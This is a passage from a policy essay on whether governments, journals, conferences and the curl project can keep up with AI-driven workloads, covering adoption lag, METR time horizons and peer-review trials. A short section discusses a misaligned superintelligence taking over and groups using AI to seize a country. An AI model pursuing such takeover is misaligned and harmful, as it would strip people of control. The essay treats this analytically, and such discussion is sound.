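Other steps are slow because a rule sets the date. Legislators serve fixed terms, and courts give each side time to reply. The US government starts preparing its budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that agencies must therefore forecast what AI will be able to do long before they can spend the money, which is difficult if not impossible. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would change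 as much in those eighteen months as it would have in fifteen years at the old pace.

Unlike human work, a waiting period delays each decision without limiting how many officials can make, because they can handle other matters while it runs. Suppose every decision in the model also needs one full period of notice. The old total was six periods, so the office now has to finish in 0.6 periods. With h at 5%, it would have no backlog problem but would still take 1.11 periods.

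Third, some steps are slow because someone wanted them to take time. Consent requires a chance to refuse, and contesting a decision requires a chance to object before it is too late. Cooling-off periods give people time to change their minds. The trading halts described earlier work this way, as did the old habit of consulting an ambassador.

A single step can be slow for all three reasons. For example, US agencies must generally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before making it final. The law requires this delay for a purpose, and the delay also gives people time to understand the proposal.

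### Rewriting the rules

Governments in a hurry can change their own rules, and often have. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined major regulations that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued between two and ten of these a year. In response to COVID-19, they issued 55, including 41 under a standing exception for "good cause", which covers emergencies. Congress also ordered some shortcuts itself, such as for the rules on emergency loans to small businesses.

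The agencies still invited public comments after publication on 99% of the 116 interim rules of this kind that GAO reviewed from 2013 to early 2025. An earlier GAO study found that agencies often amended or finalised such rules in response to comments. Acting first and consulting later may therefore keep much of the benefit of consultation if the agency is willing to revise the rule. Agencies can also get money outside the normal budget cycle. According to Brookings, the Technology Modernization Fund has paid for more than 60 projects this way, although critics complain that its application process is difficult.

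These examples are evidence against treating h, or any waiting period, as fixed. If dangerous decisions would otherwise pile up, legislators would have a strong reason to shorten notice periods or let AI settle minor cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start now by removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

But the shortcuts had drawbacks. GAO found that agencies were less likely to report the economic effects of their COVID-19 rules. Skipping public comment also removes a step that generally makes rules better and fairer and helps hold agencies to account. Consulting the public later can repair only some of this harm. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes recent rules that skipped comment and took effect before any court could review them. Even if a court later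 strikes down such a rule, a company may already have benefited from a postponed deadline. In an intelligence explosion, many decisions would be hard to reverse, so a right to object afterwards could be of very little use.

Removing people from a step can also fail to save time. Ascher argues in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) that American law requires an agency to consider the relevant factors, answer public comments and explain its reasoning. Proofreading an AI draft may not satisfy those duties, though no court has tested this. If it doesn't, agencies may need about as much human judgement as before. Former federal officials warn in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that courts may overturn rules made with AI. The agency would then have to redo the work,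 as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

How much is lost by shortening a procedure depends on what the time was for. A small company might need sixty days to hear about a proposed rule, find a lawyer and write an objection. With a good AI system it might need two days, so a shorter comment period would do it little harm, but would shut out a company without such a system. A cooling-off period gives anger time to fade, and AI can't make that happen faster.

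Governments could also make some decisions early, which would leave fewer for the busiest years without shortening any step. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some measures, such as agreements to share power after very advanced AI arrives, are feasible only if work on them starts before an intelligence explosion. In the model, settling a fifth of the decisions in advance would cut arrivals from 8 to 6.4 per period and raise the limit on h from 11.6% to 14.8%. The gain is modest, and it depends on someone foreseeing which decisions will be needed.

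## Will AI help reach governments and the public before the challenges do?

The queueing model assumed that officials had fast AI tools and used them. Real institutions take time to buy, approve and learn to use new tools. The adoption lag is the time between an AI capability becoming available and a given institution using it in earnest. A government with a long lag has to use older AI, or no AI at all, to deal with the effects of newer AI.

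### Officials and their advisers

US federal agencies publish lists of the ways they use AI. According to Brookings, which analysed the lists in April 2026, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses for 2025. That was 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, when only 21 agencies reported any.

Some of the growth in reported uses probably comes from clearer instructions about what to report. Agencies describe their own uses, often inconsistently, and leave out whatever they can't disclose. The lists also omit the work of the Department of Government Efficiency. The count is a poor measure of how much work AI does, since a tool for one office counts the same as a tool for a whole department.

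Five large agencies accounted for over half the reported uses in each of the three years. In 2025, agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses, up from 114 the year before. Those with fewer than 1,000 employees averaged five, up from four. In a crisis that involves many agencies, a small regulator without good tools could hold up much better-equipped departments.

Of the AI uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet started, so at most about 40% had become part of normal work. Contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details. From the start of 2025 until the Brookings analysis, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

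Checks on the tools have not kept up. Agencies must explain how they test and monitor "high-impact" uses, those that serve as the main basis for a decision. Agencies left out some of the required information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed in 2025.

The British government has tested Microsoft's Copilot with civil servants and built Consult, the tool that sorted responses to the water review. Those projects show that officials can use AI for ordinary work, but not how many do. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that civil servants doing sensitive work in Britain or the United States could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. A government would rely on these officials most in a confrontation.

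Some of them have since gained access. Brookings cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US Defense Department used Anthropic's model Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro. But one operation is weak evidence about the rest of the military. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who spent five months in the White House and was the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that the difficulty he had seen was getting AI into military operations at all. He thought it could take 15 to 20 years or more to connect all the military's equipment through a common system.

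There is little evidence about leaders' own offices, and most of it is anecdotal. One obstacle there is freedom of information law. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, suggested that officials need to be able to consult ChatGPT in confidence, as they would a colleague. Ball agreed, but said the law doesn't treat such exchanges that way. An adviser who expects the public to read every question may avoid asking the most useful ones. President Kennedy's advisers in 1962 also depended on privacy.

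### News audiences

The newest large survey of AI as a news source comes from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, according to the University of Oxford. In the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called it their main source. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% used social media and video networks for news, 52% used television and 51% used news organisations' websites and apps.

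Use of chatbots for news grew mainly in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in southern and eastern Europe. It did not rise in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette. Young people were about three times as likely as the oldest group to use chatbots for news, and people who follow the news intensively used them much more than people who check it once a day. So this help mostly reaches people who were already well informed.

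Low trust may help explain the low figures. Only 17% of people who don't use chatbots trust the news chatbots provide, compared with 44% of those who do, though the survey doesn't show whether trust leads to use or the other way round. Lack of access doesn't explain the figures, because weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025 in a separate study of six countries.

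Among people who do use chatbots for news, about 42% ask follow-up questions and 34% ask for summaries, the kind of help an overloaded public would need. But this help may be missing when events move fastest. Google has disabled its AI-generated search summaries for some news queries, particularly those about breaking stories, and shows a row of articles from news organisations instead. That may well be prudent, but someone searching in the first hours of a crisis could get much the same help as they would have ten years earlier.

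### What an 18-month lag costs

If a capability doubles every D months and an institution lags by L months, the newest AI is ahead of the institution's AI by a factor of 2^(L/D). The lag might be 18 months, about how far in advance US agencies start preparing their budgets, but nobody has measured the actual lag, and it will differ between institutions.

We can take the doubling time from a measure by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The measure's long-run trend had been one doubling every six or seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the doubling time was about 3.6 months in November 2026.

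| Adoption lag | Newest AI ahead by, if capability doubles every 7 months | Newest AI ahead by, if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 9 months | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 1,024-fold |

An institution with an 18-month lag therefore goes from 6-fold behind to 32-fold behind, even though its lag hasn't changed. To stay 6-fold behind, it would have to cut its lag to just over nine months. The faster pace sets it back about as much as doubling its lag would have at the old pace.

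Vaintrob (2025) points out in *The AI Adoption Gap* that a fixed lag puts an agency at a growing disadvantage in absolute terms, even when AI improves at a steady pace. Suppose an agency's AI can do one-hour tasks when the best AI can do six-hour tasks, and both double every seven months. After 21 months, the agency's AI can do eight-hour tasks and the best AI can do 48-hour tasks. The ratio is still six, but the difference has grown from five hours to 40.

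The lag may also change over time. An agency that has already bought access to an AI service may get the next model as an update, so it could adopt that model much faster than the first. But new kinds of AI may need new approvals. Vaintrob expects governments to find it especially hard to deploy agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Brookings warns that a pilot could be obsolete before it reaches full scale, in which case the agency would have learned to use an outdated tool.

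### What METR's time horizon measures

The capability that doubles in these calculations is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for four hours.

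By this measure, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models in November 2026 could do tasks of up to 27 hours. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025. The newer tests used harder tasks, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

The pace of improvement is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If it were 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, the 32-fold gap would become about 23-fold or 47-fold. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

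But the horizon is a poor measure of how useful AI would be to a ministry. According to a note by one of the original study's main authors, published by METR (2026), the tasks mostly involve software and research. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. An extrapolation from programming to all office work could therefore be wrong by a very large factor.

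Reliability is another problem. A programmer can test a piece of code by running it, so a model that fails half the time may still save effort. An official can't test a briefing on a rival's intentions this way. The METR note says that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that measuring horizons at 99% would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

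The tests also leave out most of what officials know about their own work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people and models in the tests have much less context than a professional doing the equivalent job. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months requires collaboration. A civil servant drafting a sanctions policy has to know what the minister promised last year, which departments will object and which allies have private doubts, and much of this is not written down.

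Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. When the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Evidence from AI companies also suggests that AI improves more slowly at messy work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from other benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the real-world horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.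 Naam tested extrapolations, not METR's own measurements. Still, a ministry's work is probably closer to the messy work inside these companies than to benchmark tasks.

So a ministry whose AI is 32-fold behind doesn't get 32 times less benefit from it. If it uses AI to summarise letters, and an older model already does that well, the lag may hardly matter. The lag matters most when the ministry has to deal with someone who uses the newest models, such as a hacker or a company it regulates.

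### Which problems can wait for better AI?

Officials will adopt AI some time after it becomes good enough to help them. This lag does harm only if they need the help before it ends. Suppose AI becomes able to give good advice on a problem a year before the problem becomes urgent. If officials take 18 months to adopt it, they will face the first six months of the urgent problem without it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an argument that people should work on alignment now and leave the other challenges until later. According to this argument, if superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over and no other problem will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the other problems.

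They accept this for some problems. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand today will make little difference. They also expect nanotechnology and tools for changing people's preferences to come late enough that most preparation can wait.

Other problems could arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. More powerful AI would then come too late to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. AI could also disrupt public debate before governments have AI good enough to help them respond.

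In a third set of cases, the problem comes late but the chance to deal with it comes early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last important one had barely changed in nearly 60 years.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each see some chance of winning a race to superintelligence. A country with a 20% chance of controlling everything would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the average outcome is the same without the risk of getting nothing. Both countries therefore have a reason to agree to share power, but once one of them has won, the winner no longer has that reason.

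But the winner would also have less reason to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very hard, though they think AI may help. Their case for acting early is stronger for actions that are hard to undo, such as spreading data centres across several countries, than for those that rely on a future superpower keeping its word.

They also suggest changing the order of events. Governments could try to slow the intelligence explosion, or developers could start it sooner so that it spreads over more years and its fastest period is less extreme. Starting sooner would give responders more time with good AI advice before the hardest decisions. But it would also shorten the time they have before the explosion begins, and the advice would help only those who had adopted it.

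### Adopting too late, then too fast

In April 2025, Vaintrob expected the US government to fall further behind private companies in adopting AI. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Many of the causes were long-standing, such as outdated computer systems, difficult procurement and staff who gain little from taking risks. Companies that succeed with AI also earn money and experience that help them adopt the next system.

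The evidence since then is mixed. The 69% rise in reported uses shows that agencies have been adopting AI, but nobody has a comparable count for companies, so we can't say whether the gap has widened. Brookings found that government listings for AI jobs nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024, then fell as the second Trump administration cut the federal workforce. That supports Vaintrob's concern about scarce technical talent.

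Vaintrob's second warning is that governments that adopt AI slowly now are more likely to rush into it recklessly later. After a conspicuous failure, agencies might adopt powerful AI with little testing and few staff who understand it. They would also have less bargaining power, because the industry would be more concentrated, and the systems would be more capable and therefore more dangerous if they went wrong.

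Earlier responders often changed quickly after an obvious disaster, and a frightened government might cut its adoption lag from 18 months to a few weeks. The lag calculation in the table would then show a much smaller gap in capability, but the government could be worse off than before if nobody had checked the new system.

To reduce the danger, Vaintrob recommends preparing teams of AI experts who could join the government in an emergency, and keeping safeguards light, because agencies under pressure will drop any that are too burdensome. The missing paperwork for high-impact uses suggests that agencies skip some safeguards even in calmer times.

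Vaintrob also describes the risks of steady adoption. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could use them to steer its decisions, and rival countries might respond by automating recklessly. Vaintrob therefore also wants people outside the federal government to prepare in case it never catches up, for example by setting up independent auditors or institutions in other countries. Those would help test AI, but they couldn't make decisions that require a government's authority.

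### Waiting for a different kind of government

Ball thinks it may be a mistake to put great effort into preparing today's institutions. "I expect that the entire nature of government will change because of AGI," he said, referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. He said everyone agrees that existing institutions are ageing and slow to respond, and asked why anyone would try to extend them to govern a technology that will transform government itself. He would rather first see which institutional designs become possible.

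He imagines a much smaller state, closer in size to the eighteenth-century American government, in which AI would do the technical work and people would make the political decisions. If that happened, much of the historical evidence about overloaded bureaucracies would describe organisations that no longer existed.

His other reason for waiting is that early rules are hard to change. He gave the example of AI that keeps learning after its release. Developers might achieve this by letting a model process far more text at once, which would need few new rules, or by letting it rewrite itself as it learns, which would create very different risks. A government that legislated now would have to guess which method developers will use.

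Ball has changed his position as evidence arrived. In 2024, he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced AI. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released a model that reasoned through problems at length, and he concluded that progress would be faster than he had thought. The following year, he supported a narrower bill, SB 53. He pointed out that no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented.

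That is a fair defence of waiting a year at the pace of 2024, when capability grew a little over threefold a year. But at METR's latest pace, it grows about tenfold. Wiblin objected that governments that wait until a risk is clear may not have time to put rules in place, and will lose the chance to test and improve them.

Ball's forecasts also make it risky to wait for a transformed government. He expected general superintelligence within about five to ten years, perhaps a little longer, but thought connecting the military's equipment would take 15 to 20. The civilian side could move faster, because using AI to advise officials doesn't require rewiring equipment such as submarines. But his timetable still allows for years in which superintelligence exists and much of the government works in the old way.

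He makes exceptions for threats that governments can already describe well. Quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption, so governments are right to adopt new encryption in advance. He treats biosecurity and cybersecurity similarly, though he thinks the range of possible measures is wider. His disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse is therefore smaller than it first appears, and mostly concerns problems that governments can't yet describe well.

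### If everything spreads slowly

All these arguments assume that the challenges will come quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between new AI methods, useful products built on them, and changes in how people work. They expect the effects on society to take decades, even if the methods improve very quickly.

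Electricity is their main precedent. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

They expect the slowest progress where mistakes do the most harm. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help in giving an early warning.

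If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government's slowness is less worrying. Mass unemployment caused by AI, for example, would require thousands of companies to reorganise their work, and they would face many of the same delays as the government. The concern is then how far the people who have to deal with a problem lag behind the people who create it.

### Harms that need only a few users

The argument works less well for harms that a small number of people can cause. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 criminal groups and 100 hospitals, and each has a 2% chance of learning to use a new AI tool within three months. On average, two of each will succeed. But if the groups learn independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. One group may be enough to cause a disaster, while about 98 hospitals still lack the tool that would protect them.

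Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real and that a stolen or freely released model could suddenly help attackers. They argue that society should rely on defences that don't depend on controlling AI. A terrorist with an AI-designed virus still needs materials and equipment, which governments can restrict. In cybersecurity, they expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses and fix them first.

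These defences work best when they too need only a few users. If the maintainers of a widely used program use AI to find a flaw and then repair it, thousands of organisations can install the repair without using AI themselves. A few suppliers of dangerous materials can screen their customers. But organisations still have to install each repair, and buyers can avoid screening if any supplier doesn't do it.

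Their essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission for anyone worried about a repeat of 1914 or 1962. A rival government is a single, well-funded user that can pressure others as soon as its armed forces adopt a new system, even if AI spreads slowly through the rest of the economy.

AI research is another exception. AI companies can use their own models before anyone else can, so they have almost no adoption lag. For example, Anthropic's figures for AI-led research rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that faster progress in methods matters little until people deploy the results. That is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but less reassuring about a product that a few hostile users could deploy immediately.

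Persuasion falls somewhere in between. A small group with good AI could produce a great deal of propaganda, and social media companies could use AI to find coordinated campaigns, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But people who want help judging a particular claim have to look for it. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only about 3% of everyone surveyed had asked a chatbot whether a news source was reliable, or a third of those who used chatbots for news.

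## What happens where AI already adds to the work and helps to do it?

In scientific publishing and software security, AI has already increased the number of things people have to judge, and the same people can use AI to help judge them. No crisis of the last century had both features. These cases are far less dramatic than July 1914, but they are the nearest available test of whether responders who use AI can keep up with the work it adds. They also include a count of what arrived, which the crisis studies mostly lacked.

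### arXiv's cap

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The submissions of September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

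Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small group of authors submits many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers by other authors can wait days or weeks.

arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not been through peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The evidence has to be incontrovertible, according to CERN Courier (2026), such as references to papers that don't exist. Submissions kept growing, and from 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, with no more than three active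 at once.

In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4% more than in September, despite a cap of two papers a month per submitter (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). The academic blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted that large collaborations would get round the cap, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. But the total could have risen without any evasion, because the cap allows 24 papers a year, far more than most researchers write, and so restrains only the most prolific submitters.

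The October total is also a poor test of the policy. arXiv's stated aim was to share the moderators' time more fairly, and the cap could achieve that even if submissions kept rising. A better measure would be how long an ordinary author's paper waits.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle. She reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, and accepts that this is a hard problem for volunteers. But researchers working with AI can now go from a question to a result in days, and she argues that arXiv has set the flow of science by how many hours its moderators have, instead of by how much science people are doing. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools. If the tools don't improve, the cap will keep delaying productive researchers along with careless ones.

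### Conferences that ration and conferences that recruit

In computer science, conferences review full papers and can carry as much prestige as journals. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding them. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules, so they limited each author to five papers. The public list shows 1,665 submissions to STOC.

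The programme committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member, although outside reviewers share the reading. With 800 papers, there would have been about eight per member.

STOC also made submitting a paper more work. Authors must put their names on their papers and let the organisers publish them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require one author to give a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. That author may use AI to prepare the slides but must present in person. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

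A reviewer can judge a talk in half an hour, while checking a difficult proof may take days. But a correct and important proof could fail because its author explains it badly, and a proof with a gap could pass because its author speaks well. The committee calls the new rules experiments and will not announce its decisions until 1 February 2027.

STOC's rules may also have added to arXiv's load. Its call for papers required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the 2 November deadline. Many would have posted them there anyway, but the rule probably moved some of them into October, a record month for arXiv.

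The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, has grown faster. According to the STOC committee, ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, but this can do little to reduce the total, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before.

ICLR's other new limit ties submissions to reviewing capacity. Authors may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference, but they can submit more if their team includes a qualified reviewer. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of those before review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. They admit that the new rule tempts qualified reviewers to lend their names to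 papers they didn't work on, and that it will hold back some good newcomers.

The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) instead recruited more reviewers. According to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, submissions rose from about 15,000 for 2025 to more than 30,000 for 2026. Over the same period, the reviewing committee nearly tripled to more than 28,000 people, so the number of papers per member fell from roughly one and a half to just over one.

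This is the clearest case in which human capacity kept pace with a load that doubled in a year. But Biswas and colleagues warn that recruiting so widely can bring in less experienced reviewers. Recruiting this way also depends on the people who add to the load being qualified to help with it, as they often are at academic conferences. Even in academia, the supply of reviewers can run out. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) describes how a journal turned down a paper unread because it had more submissions than it could review. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months, while declining more requests than ever.

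### Trials of AI-assisted reviewing

AAAI also gave an AI review to every paper that reached full review, 22,977 in all. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar per paper.

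Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. They led by the most, 0.67 points, on finding technical errors. They were worse than human reviews at telling major problems from minor ones and somewhat more likely to contain errors. People chose whether to respond, so the ratings may not represent all authors and committee members.

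The committee members' answers are more informative about capacity. Around 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. AAAI did not remove any human reviewers, so the pilot gave the committee one more document to read per paper. This improved the information available, but it did not show that fewer people could have done the job.

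Two randomised trials tested more limited help. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly chose about half of the reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive AI comments, for example on vague criticisms. Of the reviewers who got comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews averaged 80 words longer, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found them more informative. This is good evidence that AI can improve reviewers' work, but it did so by getting them to do more of it.

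The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers in 2026, after submissions had nearly quadrupled in three years. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to assess the work. The policies made almost no difference to acceptance rates, which were 27.0% and 26.5%.

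The trial compared policies on AI use, but reviewers didn't always follow them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the looser policy, 91.5% reported using one, and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. Reviewers often blamed violations on their workload or on uncertainty about what was allowed. Those who used AI generally thought it saved them time, but the trial didn't measure how much. The trial suggests that modest AI help does no obvious damage to decisions, and that a rule against AI is hard to enforce on busy people.

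Newer models may be able to do much more. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of 124 scholarly papers with 134 human reviews from a service that pays experts well for detailed comments. Another company's AI model judged the pairs of reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews did better on every criterion and made incorrect claims about a third as often. King and Worthington did not test whether the reviews improved the papers, or what would happen if whole fields switched to AI reviewing. They also describe two recent comparisons on journal manuscripts with conflicting results. In one, human reports on 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's.

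AI can therefore write useful reviews in almost any quantity. In all of these trials, people still decided which papers to accept, so the trials don't show how many more papers a conference could handle with the same staff.

### Security reports to curl

The software project curl gives a closer view of a small team under a sudden surge of work. curl transfers data over the internet, and so many other programs use it that it runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to the security company AISLE (2026). Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, publishes unusually frank accounts of how his team handles reports of security flaws.

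In September 2025, the flow of security reports to curl was manageable. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) says that a security team of seven received three or four reports a week. On average, someone replied within the first hour. Most reports did not describe a real security problem, and the team dismissed them quickly.

Many AI-written reports of that period were worthless. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, includes an example that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, which removed one reason to submit worthless ones.

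Then the reports improved, which made the problem worse. Stenberg (2026) explained in *ignore the slop* that, by October, almost no invented reports had arrived since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all prepared at least partly with AI, and most were accurate. The team could often reject a bad report at a glance, but a plausible one takes hours or days to assess. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

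Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 describes a peak of about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed, around twenty times the rate of a year earlier. Stenberg spent most of the week sorting, answering and fixing them.

The project responded by letting more people help. It had previously kept reports private while it worked on them, so that attackers would not learn about a flaw before users had a fix. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), the project announced that from 26 October it would handle all but the most serious reports in public. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below that level of seriousness. Anyone can now help to assess these reports and check the fixes. Stenberg acknowledged that each report would take as much work as before, and that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

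The curl team could not refuse the minor reports, because software flaws receive public identifiers, called CVEs, under a shared international programme. If curl declined to issue one for a genuine vulnerability, the reporter could appeal and someone else would issue it. The team did limit proposed code changes, and each contributor may now have only two open at a time. It also raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, so that it could treat more of the far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs.

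On 5 November the AI company Anthropic, whose free scanning service curl had joined, sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, broke them down:

| The team's verdict | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the issue backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described. Many reports proposed a fix, and some of these were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the change. By 18 November, 11 of the 41 real problems were still unfixed.

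In under two weeks, the team judged all 45 reports and dealt with about 30 genuine problems. A year earlier, it had received only three or four reports a week, most of them easy to dismiss. But Stenberg wrote in October that all the key maintainers felt strained and overloaded, and in November he wondered whether to leave the scanning programme if its findings remained so trivial. The team kept working through the reports, but its procedures changed several times within a year and its members were close to their limit.

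The curl project had a better experience with AISLE, whose engineers also use AI tools to look for flaws in curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits them with finding 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual. AISLE's staff also wrote several dozen changes to the code themselves, and Stenberg praised the skilled people behind the company's detailed findings. Both companies used AI to find flaws, but AISLE also supplied people to do some of the work that followed.

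All this evidence comes from one project, and mostly from Stenberg's own account. Few programs receive as much scrutiny as curl, so a typical project probably gets fewer reports. It may also have nobody like Stenberg to deal with them.

### Courts and agencies

Public bodies have less freedom to limit submissions than a conference, which can tell an author to come back next year. A court can't normally refuse a complaint because too many other people have complained that month, and American agencies have a legal duty to answer the public's comments on proposed rules. If AI makes complaints and comments easier to write, these bodies have to handle them faster or let the queue grow.

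Sorting responses is the easy part to speed up, as the British government did with the Consult tool in its water review. Such a tool would work well on a campaign in which 10,000 people use AI to make the same point in different words, because their responses would all fall under one theme.

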